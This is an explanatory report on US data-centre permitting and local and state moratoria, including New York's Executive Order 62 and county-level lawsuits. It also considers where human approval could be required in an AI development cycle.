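# Data-centre siting rules and human approval of AI development, and how far they could slow AI

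## How a data centre gets permission and how an AI model is developed

A data centre is a building or campus of servers, with their power supply and cooling. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) depend on data centres because training AI models and running them for users takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". Two kinds of rule can make the growth of AI depend on a human decision. Siting rules cover land use, the environment and grid connections, and they determine whether and where a developer may build a data centre. Approval rules would require a person or an agency to consent before a company trains, changes or releases an AI model. The two belong to different branches of law, but both raise the question of how needing permission affects the growth of AI.

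Many data-centre siting rules are in force across the United States, but most approval rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are still proposals or company policy.

Data-centre siting and AI development are both current political issues. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws banning or restricting data centres as of August 2026. In a CBS News exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

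### The approvals a data centre needs

Engineers measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Loudoun County in Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, puts a typical data centre at 30 to 200 MW and all its data centres together at 3 GW or more, according to Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026). SWCA, a permitting consultancy, estimates in *From Dirt to Data* that developers of a modern AI campus often request 50 to 500 MW from the grid.

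A data centre needs approval from several bodies. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout for lawmakers, lists a local land authority, several state environmental divisions, the electric utility and its regulator, and building and fire officials. Details vary by state, but the bodies involved are much the same elsewhere.

Zoning usually comes first. A city or county divides its land into districts and lists the uses it allows in each. Where data centres are a by-right use, staff check the plans against written standards and must approve any plan that complies. Loudoun County described its duty this way when it still allowed many data centres by right. Elsewhere, the developer needs a discretionary permit, which officials may refuse or attach conditions to after weighing the project. Virginia calls this permit a special exception, while other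 places call it a conditional or special use permit. Officials also have discretion over whether to rezone land.

On 18 March 2025, Loudoun's supervisors voted 7–2 to require a special exception for data centres in districts that had allowed them by right. This adds a staff review, then public hearings before both the Planning Commission and the elected Board, according to *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods. Neighbouring Prince William County voted 8–0 on 22 September 2026 to end most by-right approvals, with a grace period to 21 December, according to Potomac Local's *Gainesville residents seek 12-month data center pause* (2026).

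The discretionary route adds four to eight months per project in Loudoun, according to Acres' *The Permitting Gauntlet*. Acres sells land data, so this is an industry estimate rather than a measurement. It is consistent with the looser estimate of "months rather than days or weeks" that developers' advisers gave for permitting in general in ITPro's *The biggest hurdles for data center contruction*.

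A data centre allowed by right still needs a substation, which may require its own discretionary permit. One landowner claims in a lawsuit that its by-right data centres cannot operate because Loudoun County refused a substation in September 2026 (FOX 5 DC, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*).

State or regional agencies issue air permits under the federal Clean Air Act. For data centres, these cover emissions from backup diesel engines, and from gas turbines if the site generates its own power. The strictest review applies when a site's potential emissions pass certain thresholds, even if its actual emissions stay lower. Developers can avoid that review by accepting an enforceable cap on emissions, which makes the site a "synthetic minor source", as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains. S&P Global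 reports that data centres often take the minor-source route because it is faster.

The agencies that issue air permits have less room to refuse a project than a county board has, because they apply emission limits and do not consider whether the neighbours want it. But Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* warns that air permitting often takes longer than local approval. Utah, for example, gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft approval, and some projects must first monitor the air on site, which adds about a year. In May 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting developers build the non-emitting parts of a project before they receive the air permit, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). If adopted, the rule would delay less of the construction, but the permit would take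 as long as before.

If a data centre buys water from an existing supplier, the state has little to review. A developer that wants its own water right faces a public notice and, in Utah, a 20-day period for protests. Its legal exposure can last long after that period ends. In much of the American West, a water right is property with a place in a queue, and holders of older rights take their share first in a dry year. Stanford Law School points out that a city's approval is of little use there without a water right of sufficient priority. Discharging wastewater directly into a river or an aquifer requires another permit, with at least 30 days for comment in Utah.

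Grid connection means the approval and physical works that let a site draw power from the public network. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the new load. A state utility commission may have to approve the contract, and the site may also need new lines or substations. These decisions involve both technical and commercial judgement. McGuireWoods says that, of the measures still missing, a clear federal framework for connecting large loads would speed up projects most, although in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to examine their rules. Grid connection can take longer than any other step. MMCG Invest says OpenAI avoided a delay of "up to five years" in Abilene, Texas, by generating power from gas on site, but this figure is an upper bound from an investor-side source with an interest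 in the matter. On-site turbines also need an air permit, so this approach replaces one approval with another.

Building and fire permits come last, and every project needs them. Local officials check the structure, fuel storage, batteries and fire suppression against published codes, inspect the work and clear the building for occupancy. They generally hold no public comment period, and they have little discretion.

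Many of these reviews run side by side, which matters for any estimate of delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that zoning takes 8 months, an air permit 18 and a grid connection 60, and that all three start together. The developer waits for the slowest:

max(8, 18, 60) = 60 months.

How much a 12-month pause on zoning delays a data centre depends on the project's other steps. The pause lengthens zoning from 8 months to 20, but if the 60-month grid connection proceeds at the same time, the total wait is still 60 months. If the developer generates its own power instead of connecting to the grid, the pause lengthens the wait from 18 months to 20. If the utility will not start work until zoning is approved, the pause adds the full 12 months, lengthening the wait from 68 months (8 + 60) to 80.

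### Why a pause is lawful in one state and not in the next

A moratorium is a pause, usually temporary, on accepting or granting applications for a kind of development. Commissioners in Manatee County, Florida, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres on 8 October 2026 and stopped taking applications for building permits, site plans, development orders and agreements, special permits, rezonings and plan amendments (Lane, 2026, *Manatee County passes moratorium on data centers*). The moratorium covers nearly every local step described above, but not the state's air permit or the utility's studies.

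State law determines whether a county may do this. Under the US Constitution, the states rather than the federal government hold the general authority to regulate for health, safety and welfare, known as the police power. They give part of it to cities and counties through zoning statutes. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) traces most of those statutes to a model act that the Commerce Department first printed in 1924. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926 in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* and told judges to let a zoning decision stand if its validity is fairly debatable.

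States differ in how much power they give local governments. About 31 apply a version of Dillon's Rule, which limits a local government to the powers the state expressly grants, those necessarily implied by the grants, and those essential to the local government's purposes. Courts resolve doubts against the local government. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state forbids it. Many states combine the two, often applying home rule to cities and Dillon's Rule to counties or townships.

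At least eighteen states have statutes authorising development moratoria, usually with time limits. California requires a four-fifths vote and limits a moratorium to 45 days at first and two years in all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2001 that the state's municipalities have no power to impose moratoria. New Jersey forbids nearly all development moratoria by statute.

Counties' power to pause data-centre applications differs sharply between Maryland and Virginia. Maryland's home-rule counties can pause applications, and Montgomery County imposed a six-month pause by executive order in June 2026 (Venable, *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, 2026). Virginia is a strict Dillon's Rule state, and its Supreme Court struck down Fairfax County's freeze on the filing of site plans in 1975 because no statute allowed it. Loudoun's county attorney told his board in July 2026 that moratoria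 remain unlawful in Virginia outside narrow circumstances such as a water crisis.

Some Virginia localities have adopted pauses anyway. Bommarito found none in the state in April 2026, but Front Royal and Warren County adopted a moratorium in June, and on 17 November Loudoun's supervisors voted to defer action on certain data-centre and substation applications for up to 12 months. The pause seems designed to avoid the legal problem, as Business News This Week describes it. The Board postpones its own final hearings and votes, but developers may still file, staff keep reviewing, and cases nearing a statutory deadline can get an exception. ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* reports instead that the county stopped accepting applications. The difference could matter in court because the 1975 ruling concerned a freeze on filing. Business News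 This Week's account fits the attorney's advice better, though neither outlet is a strong source.

Federal law limits how far governments can restrict building. The Constitution requires government to pay for property it takes, and landowners have argued that a pause on building is a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that 32 months of moratoria around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking, but it said that pauses of more than a year deserve special scepticism. Developers may also have a vested right, which protects them against rules adopted after they obtained a permit or spent money relying on one. A state can also remove the decision from local governments through preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. West Virginia did this in 2025 for data centres that the state certifies.

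A government's power over land use ends at its boundary, so a developer that is refused permission can build the same project somewhere else. This is known as displacement. Acres, which has an interest in the matter, claims that $3 billion to $5 billion of Virginia construction has already gone to Texas, Ohio and other states. An approval rule for AI would apply to the AI developer's work rather than to a piece of land, so its effects would show up inside the company.

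### One development cycle

A development cycle is one round of designing, training, testing and deploying a new model or version. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. In pre-training, the developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This is the stage of development that depends most on data centres. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes thousands of chips working as a single system, in clusters that can need hundreds of megawatts and that operators cannot easily split up or move.

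Further training makes that raw predictor useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also have it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to success, a method called reinforcement learning. Staff and sometimes outsiders then measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and check whether it follows instructions.

Internal use means a developer using its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it to the public. Employees may have the model write code, run experiments or help design its successor. If AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Public release is the last step. The developer can offer the model through an app, sell other firms access for use in their software, or publish the weights, which nobody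 can recall afterwards.

In practice, these stages overlap. Developers test half-trained models, staff may start using a model while testing continues, and companies keep updating models after release. Anyone drafting an approval rule has to decide what counts as a new version, and a vague definition could miss most changes or catch all of them.

### Four places for a human sign-off

A human sign-off is a decision that a named person or body must make before a development cycle may continue. There are four natural places for one.

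| Sign-off before | What the reviewer can examine | How often the question comes up |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The plan, the compute and data it calls for, and results from earlier models | Seldom for the largest runs, constantly for small experiments |
| Adopting a change that an AI system wrote | The code or training setting itself, with its test results | Potentially many times a day |
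| Internal use | A working model and its test results | Once per model or major version |
| Release | The same, plus experience from internal use | Once per release |

A sign-off before training is the least informed, because the model does not yet exist, but a training run that needs hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. A sign-off before release is based on far more evidence, but by then the company may have used the model for months to build the next one. Only a sign-off before internal use, or on each AI-written change, involves a person in that process. Reviewing each change gives the closest control but takes the most labour, and a reviewer with hundreds of changes waiting may approve them without reading them.

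Who gives approval matters as much as where it is required. A company's own staff know the system well and can approve a step within hours, but they answer to the firm that pays for any delay, and the firm can rewrite its policy. A public agency is independent of that pressure and its decisions can have the force of law, but it needs an application, expert staff, time to review the application and usually an appeals process.

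An agency that approves AI models could follow either of the two zoning procedures. Under a by-right check, it would have to approve any model that passed a published list of tests. Under discretionary review, like a county board hearing a special exception, it could refuse a model after weighing the whole case. A bill that uses only the word "licence" could mean either. A developer can largely predict how long a by-right check will take from the length of the tests, but under discretionary review it cannot be sure of approval at all.

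## New York's one-year pause on state permits

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to pause data-centre permits statewide, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order stops the state's environmental agency from granting discretionary permits to large data centres while another department studies their effects. It does not apply to routine (by-right) approvals or local decisions.

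New York had nine operating data centres with a combined capacity of 205 MW, compared with 17,378 MW in Virginia, according to figures from the market-intelligence company Cleanview cited in Getlen's *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (2026). Developers wanted to build far more. By May 2026 the queue for connection to the state's grid held requests for nearly 12 GW, more than 8 GW of which had joined in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

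### Which projects the order holds back

The order applies to data centres that use, or can use, 50 MW or more. Facilities on the same or adjoining sites are counted together, according to the section-by-section summary in ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, so a developer cannot avoid the order by splitting a campus into 49 MW buildings. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, as is Empire AI, the state's research consortium, which has a supercomputer in Buffalo.

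The Department of Environmental Conservation must put on hold every application, existing or new, for a discretionary permit to build or expand a covered project, unless it ruled the application complete before 14 July. A complete application is ready for review but not yet approved. The department may also ask any applicant in writing whether its project involves a data centre. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, think this power extends the order's reach considerably, because a developer cannot avoid the pause by calling its project something else.

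Existing data centres can keep running, but expansions that need a new discretionary permit must wait. Kosek and Lee think the order does not affect permit renewals for projects under construction, but they advise clients to confirm this with the department. Towns and counties can still grant zoning and building permits.

The order also leaves out approvals that involve no discretion. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) gives two examples: registrations, and coverage under the state's existing general permits for wastewater. This gap could be large, because a developer that buys water from a town and keeps its emissions low enough to register, rather than apply for a full air permit, might not need any of the approvals the order pauses. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, warned in readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) that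 even the largest data centres can sometimes avoid state permits, depending on where and how developers build them. It wants the state to consider a mandatory permit for every new or expanding data centre.

### When the pause ends

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service submits a final environmental study and its findings, although Hochul describes it as lasting a year. Lawyers disagree about whether the study has a deadline. Kosek and Lee say it is due within 12 months, but they also call the one-year figure a target. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline in the order, and Davis Polk tells clients that their applications are on hold indefinitely. ISOC LIVE's summary also suggests that the study has no deadline, because it lists a twelve-month deadline only for a separate report on water withdrawals. If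 there is no deadline, the pause could continue past July 2027 without being extended.

The study is a generic environmental impact statement, which assesses a whole class of projects rather than a single site. It is part of a case that the state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, had already opened on grid connections for large customers. The commission's *Interconnection Reforms for Large Loads* (2026) sets out the principle behind the case, "beneficiary pays", which means that new large customers pay the costs they create for the grid.

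The Commission published a draft scope for the study on 17 September, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a staff report on a local news site. The draft covers subjects including water, wildlife, farmland, noise, public health and energy use. On 16 October, 56 legislators asked for a 120-day comment period and five public hearings. If counted from 17 September, that period would end on 15 January 2027, leaving six months before the governor's target date to settle the scope, write the study, take public comments on it and publish the findings.

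Others want a broader study. Earthjustice and 23 allied groups told the Commission in November that the draft concentrates on the technical side of grid connection and gives too little attention to bills, air and water. They also object to its "no action" scenario, which assumes that data centres continue to be built, and ask for a comparison with a scenario in which New York adds none. New York City's government asked for more analysis of cumulative effects. These requests may improve the study, but they could also lengthen the pause, which lasts as long as the study does.

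### The terms the state wants afterwards

The order required Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to write a Community Investment Framework to help local governments bargain with developers. The agency published the framework on 15 September. It recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million per megawatt of demand, according to CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. That is $50 million for a 50 MW data centre. The community and the developer would negotiate the timing, and the money could go to a local fund or to needs such as roads, sewers, housing, schools and childcare, according to WKBW's *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*.

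The Framework is guidance and does not require developers to pay, but the sums it recommends are large. One developer plans a 300 MW data centre in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, at a stated cost of $2 billion, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research centre. At the recommended rate, the developer would pay the community $300 million, or 15% of that cost.

Hochul has said she wants binding rules too. In October she said data centres should go only to communities that want them and should not ask for "a single tax break", as WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports. She also wants them to supply their own power or pay a premium for electricity. The order asks the Department of Public Service to consider a Grid Acceleration Fund, through which data centres could pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool.

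These terms could affect developers for much longer than the pause. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* argues that the requirements a government adopts during any moratorium may matter more than the moratorium itself.

### Why the governor did not sign the legislature's bill

The legislature had already passed its own pause, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June 2026, after cutting its length from three years to one. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by 23 November and has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). DLA Piper compares the two measures in detail. Their main differences are:

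| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 14 July 2026 | Passed on 4 June 2026, not yet law in late November |
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| End of the pause | When the state submits its final study | One year after the act takes effect |
| Projects spared | Those with applications ruled complete before 14 July | Those under construction when the act takes effect |
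| Lasting duties on developers | None yet | Rules on renewable power, labour, public hearings and payments to host communities |

The act's renewable-power and labour rules would start at 5 MW, so they would cover projects well below 20 MW. Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that large data centres would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. According to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, builders would have to use American iron and steel, and the state would set energy-efficiency goals for new and existing data centres.

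The act's one-year pause would end at least six months before the state had the findings of the act's study. The Rockefeller Institute says the final report is due no sooner than 18 months after enactment. Hochul's order avoids that problem but leaves developers not knowing when they can proceed. If she signs the act in December 2026 and it takes effect at once, its pause would run to December 2027 and would also stop projects between 20 and 50 MW.

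According to Kosek and Lee, Hochul's office said she used an order because it could take effect immediately, whereas the act was complex and needed further work. WilmerHale suggests that she may also have been unsure whether the concerns were well founded, or which rules would address them.

Politics probably mattered too. In May Hochul said she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium". She reversed herself in July and made the pause a centrepiece of her re-election campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Her order was also easier for the industry to accept. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told WXXI News that it preferred her approach to the legislature's.

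### The case for the pause

Hochul's main argument is that other customers may have to pay for grid equipment and power meant for data centres. Utilities build lines and secure power for proposed centres, but a developer may then cancel or use less power than it requested. Economists call the unused equipment a stranded asset. New York's existing data centres are too small to account for much of what households now pay, so her argument concerns the nearly 12 GW of requests in the queue.

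Virginia offers some evidence of what could follow. Its legislature's research commission estimated that unconstrained demand would double the state's power needs within ten years, mainly because of data centres, and that the new infrastructure would probably raise costs for all customers. Getlen also quotes Juan Arias of the property-data company CoStar, who says that US electricity prices have risen to nearly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour after more than a decade at 14 or 15, and blames data centres for much of the increase. The rise coincided with the growth of data centres, but many things affect electricity prices, so the Virginia commission's analysis is better evidence.

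Hochul also pointed to water supplies and noise when she signed the order, according to *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026). The owner of Fishkill Farms, in the Hudson Valley, told WAMC that the aquifer supplying his farm has run dry in past years and that he has had to truck water in. Near Massena, in the north of the state, a proposed 635 MW data centre would have 316 diesel generators, and the Rockefeller Institute reports local concern about their noise and fumes.

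Some supporters also see the pause as a way to resist AI itself. State Senator Rachel May told a meeting in Syracuse that data centres serve a technology "we cannot control", which she expects to put millions of people out of work, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026). The order doesn't directly address either concern, because it regulates buildings and a company can train the same model in another state.

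WXXI News reports that a Siena University poll in August found two-to-one support for the pause, but that only 2% of likely voters in a Quinnipiac University poll in October called AI data centres the most important issue in the race for governor. These polls are better evidence of public opinion than Hochul's re-election in November, which the New York Public Interest Research Group said proved that New Yorkers largely oppose AI data centres.

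### The case against it

Opponents expect New York to lose investment. Nina Roket, a partner at the law firm Olshan, told Getlen that uncertainty about future rules would end financing for New York sites and interest in them, and send the deals to other states. Brent Gilfedder of King & Spalding asked why a developer hoping to start construction within two or three years would choose New York. He also expected some developers to shrink their projects to 30, 40 or 49 MW. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, accused her of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world" and asked why she had not prepared rules in the previous four years.

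Roket and Gilfedder spoke within nine days of the signing, so they were making predictions. Their predictions are plausible because the threshold gives developers a reason to build smaller, and Davis Polk advises clients to consider doing so. The argument about uncertainty is stronger than the one about twelve lost months, because even a developer whose wait for a grid connection will outlast the pause has to choose a site without knowing what the state will charge.

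The Tonawanda project may be in that position. Its application was already on hold by early June, six weeks before the order, because of a backlog at the grid operator, and the developer said it still planned to go ahead. Local decisions can matter more than the state's pause. In June, before Hochul acted, East Fishkill adopted a three-year moratorium that blocked a proposed 1 GW data centre, potentially the state's largest.

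The early lawsuits that WilmerHale describes challenge county moratoria in Texas, North Carolina and California, not New York's order. The order may be harder to challenge in one respect, because it does not affect the local permits that developers often use to claim vested rights.

### Maine, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Virginia

Maine nearly acted first, with a bill, LD 307, that was stricter than New York's order. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred the state and its municipalities from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centres of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027. A new council would have reported by 1 February 2027, leaving nine months to write rules before the pause ended.

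Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026, although she agreed that a moratorium was appropriate. She objected to its effect on one project, a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. In her veto message, Mills said the project already had a contract and several permits, would bring at least 100 permanent jobs, and would reuse the mill's buildings, water and electrical equipment (Office of the Maine Governor, 2026). She said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay.

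The House had passed LD 307 by 79 votes to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, according to the Sun Journal. Those majorities, 56% and 62% of those voting, were short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. According to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the veto probably killed the bill, and LegiScan's *ME LD307* lists it as vetoed. Mills had promised to issue an executive order setting up a commission to study data centres instead. Maine therefore has no statewide pause, because Mills vetoed the bill over a missing exemption, not because she opposed a pause.

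In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator in October 2026 to pause permits, after a ban on projects involving state land. The trade publication DCD calls this a "de facto" moratorium in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. Like Hochul, Kotek went through an environmental agency rather than the legislature, but her request is weaker than an order because its effect depends on what the regulator does.

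Pennsylvania reportedly has a law that makes local consent a condition of state permits, but this is unconfirmed. Such a law would give each community a veto with no end date, whereas New York's order pauses the state's own decisions and leaves communities free to make theirs. It would also differ from Pennsylvania's HB 2533, a bill for a three-year moratorium on data centres of 25 MW or more. In June 2026, the Rockefeller Institute listed that bill as introduced but not passed.

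A statewide pause in Virginia would affect far more computing power than one in New York, but Virginia has only proposals. HB 1515 would stop new data centres of 1 MW or more until utilities had met all outstanding connection requests, or until July 2028. As of June, it too had been introduced but not passed. In October a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium, according to DCD. Virginia's counties generally cannot impose moratoria themselves, so a broad pause there would probably require state legislation.

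## County and city pauses, and the lawsuits against them

Counties, cities and towns, rather than states, have imposed most of the pauses on data centres in the United States. Nearly 500 communities had paused or banned data centres by 7 October 2026, according to the most recent national count for data centres alone, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). In late June, Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) put the total since 2023 at more than 300, most of them from 2026.

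Other counts from the summer and autumn of 2026 range from 54 to 632. The Bipartisan Policy Center found 54 local moratoria in July, according to S&P Global. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities listed 76 local governments in August, including a few whose attempts failed. Both lists are incomplete, since researchers at Georgia Tech found almost 40 pauses in Georgia alone. Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026) gives the count of 632 jurisdictions, which comes from GatherGov, a company that searches the meeting records of more than 9,000 cities and counties. GatherGov may catch pauses that others miss, but it also has a commercial interest in a large number. The Georgetown Climate Center counted more than 530 local laws, rather than communities, and included restrictions that fall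 short of a ban.

The growth is easier to see within North Carolina, where Bommarito found 16 adopted or proposed pauses on data centres in April. When the town of Mooresville adopted a 12-month pause on 2 November, 56 other municipalities in the state already had one, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026).

### What Bommarito's survey found

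Michael Bommarito, a legal-technology researcher affiliated with Stanford, published the most detailed study of these pauses in April 2026. He reports that at least 222 communities in 30 states had enacted moratoria on data centres, solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage. About 207 of the 222 entries in his list mention data centres.

Bommarito's own data support a somewhat lower figure. The 222 entries are legal instruments rather than communities, and they come from just over 180 local jurisdictions and a few states. In April, 148 of them (two-thirds) were in force, 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. Governments had therefore adopted 198 of them at some point.

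Of the 213 instruments with a recorded date, 59 are from 2025 and 130 are from the first four months of 2026. Ohio has the most, with 35, followed by Michigan with 34 and Georgia with 24. Bommarito finds that pauses cluster where developers have proposed very large projects. Michigan, for instance, had at least 16 potential sites across ten counties by December 2025, and about 34 communities there adopted pauses between November 2025 and April 2026.

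Bommarito used AI at most stages of the research. AI agents and systematic searches gathered about 4,400 documents, including ordinances, minutes, reports and news articles. A language model sorted 3,925 PDF files by their first five pages and marked 709 as related to moratoria. The model then extracted about 60 facts from each, such as the length of the pause and the permits it covered, and rated its confidence. Bommarito kept the 348 records that scored at least 0.40 out of 1. He checked that every record had the right place and state, but he did not formally test whether a second reader would code the texts the same way.

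Those 348 texts have serious drafting faults. About 59% don't define the use they pause, 77% contain no exemptions, and 25% give no findings, the written reasons a court would look for. Only 24% give detailed ones. Without a definition, a developer may argue that its "server farm" is not a data centre, while an office with a server room may find that the pause applies to it.

These percentages probably overstate how common the faults are. Many of the documents are minutes or agenda packets that describe a pause without quoting it in full, so a clause missing from the document may still be in the law. When Bommarito expanded his sample from 98 texts to 348, adding more minutes and motions, the share without findings rose from 14% to 25%. He identifies the legal form (ordinance, resolution, motion or executive order) of only about 53% of the texts. The survey is good evidence that careless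 drafting is common, but its percentages are less reliable.

### What makes a pause hold up in court

A local government can impose a pause only if state law gives it the power to do so. It can then use either an interim zoning ordinance or an ordinance based on its general police power. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes data centres from the uses that zoning allows, and it must go through the notices and hearings that state law requires for any zoning change. A police-power ordinance is quicker to pass, but if a court decides that it really regulates land use, the court may strike it down for skipping the zoning procedure.

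Courts can also strike down a pause because of how it was adopted. In several states, they hold that a local government can suspend an ordinance only by passing another ordinance. In 1993 the South Carolina Court of Appeals struck down a pause on building permits because the city council had adopted it by a simple motion. In Georgia, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in 2001 that a temporary moratorium is not final legislative action, and local governments routinely adopt pauses by resolution.

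Written findings are the main evidence of why a government acted. North Carolina requires a local government to state the problem and the alternatives it considered, list the approvals it is suspending, set and justify an end date, and describe the work it will do during the pause. It must then do that work. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a moratorium is valid only if the government acts in good faith and proceeds promptly with its study. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), written from a developer's point of view, says courts have yet to settle what happens when a government fails to complete the tasks it listed for the pause.

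Courts also look at how long the pause lasts. The median pause in Bommarito's survey is 365 days, and according to The Legal 500, courts generally treat about 12 months as reasonable. Extensions carry more legal risk. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025 and extended it until June 2026 while it wrote new zoning rules. Bommarito thinks it is safest to end the pause on a fixed date or when the new rules take effect, whichever comes first. The city of Mason, Michigan, used this design and lifted a 90-day pause after less than five weeks.

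When a developer claims that a pause has taken its property, courts usually apply the three-part test from *Penn Central* (1978), a Supreme Court case about a New York railway station. They weigh the economic harm, the developer's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under this test, but their case gets stronger the more money they have spent, which is why exemptions for approved projects protect the government as well as the developer. New Orleans went further and created an appeal in which the developer can show what it had reasonably expected. The appeal costs $1,000 and produces a decision within 120 days.

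Vested rights can exempt a project from an otherwise lawful pause, but states differ on when those rights begin. The Legal 500 notes that in some states a developer that owns land and holds a permit still has no takings claim until it has started physical work. That rule is hard on data-centre developers, who spend heavily on land, engineering and power contracts before they break ground.

Developers can also argue that a pause violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by treating data centres worse than other industrial buildings. The Legal 500 describes this argument as particularly important. Bommarito thinks it will usually fail, because the electricity demand, water use and noise of data centres give a government rational grounds to treat them differently. He sees more legal risk for a county that approves one data centre and then adopts a pause as soon as a second developer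 applies.

### Hill County, Texas

Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt a data-centre moratorium. RCM Hill, a developer, sued in federal court on 27 May 2026 and asked for $100 million in damages. It argued that the county had no power to impose the pause, because Texas counties, unlike cities, generally cannot zone land.

The commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. According to WilmerHale, RCM Hill then dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. That was only 0.1% of what it had asked for, but the developer had already got rid of the pause.

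No court ruled on the county's powers, so the case sets no precedent. But it shows how the threat of damages can end a pause before any court rules, especially in a county with a small budget. Texas cities are in a stronger position because they can zone. Denton's city council unanimously adopted a 90-day pause after the November midterms, and Fort Worth was considering a similar one, according to CBS News.

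### Chatham County, North Carolina

In Chatham County, the developer ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data centre because a county zoning permit had confirmed that the project was a "use permitted by right". It argues that it therefore has vested rights under state law that protect the project from the moratorium, and it has asked the court to invalidate the moratorium itself. It also alleges that the moratorium came out of "closed-door" discussions among county officials.

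The moratorium avoids the faults that Bommarito found in many others. It cites the state statute that authorises it, covers data centres and related uses such as cryptocurrency mining, and ends when the county adopts new zoning rules or on 11 February 2027, whichever comes first. The case is therefore a useful test, because even a well-drafted moratorium can't block a developer whose rights vested before it began.

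North Carolina's statute exempts projects from such pauses if they have a building permit, an accepted application for a special use permit or a vested development plan. The developer's zoning permit helps its case, but the court must decide whether the permit counts as one of these approvals or creates a vested right in some other way. The county justified the pause partly by finding that its zoning ordinance did not define data processing or other data-centre uses. That justification is harder to defend if, as the developer says, the county had confirmed in writing that zoning allowed the project.

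If the developer wins on vested rights alone, its project could go ahead while the pause continues for everyone else. If the pause ends before the court rules, the question of vested rights will probably come up again, because the developer would also want protection from the new zoning rules.

### Imperial County, California

California lets a county adopt an interim ordinance immediately, without the usual zoning procedure, but only if the county finds a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. In Imperial County, the developer of what would be the state's largest data centre argues that local opposition is not such a threat.

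California's courts have read the requirement narrowly. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled against Huntington Park, which had paused new charter schools after receiving enquiries and meeting possible applicants. The court held that these early contacts were not an immediate threat. Imperial County may be able to argue that its case is different if the developer's project was further along, but it would still need evidence of harm from the project.

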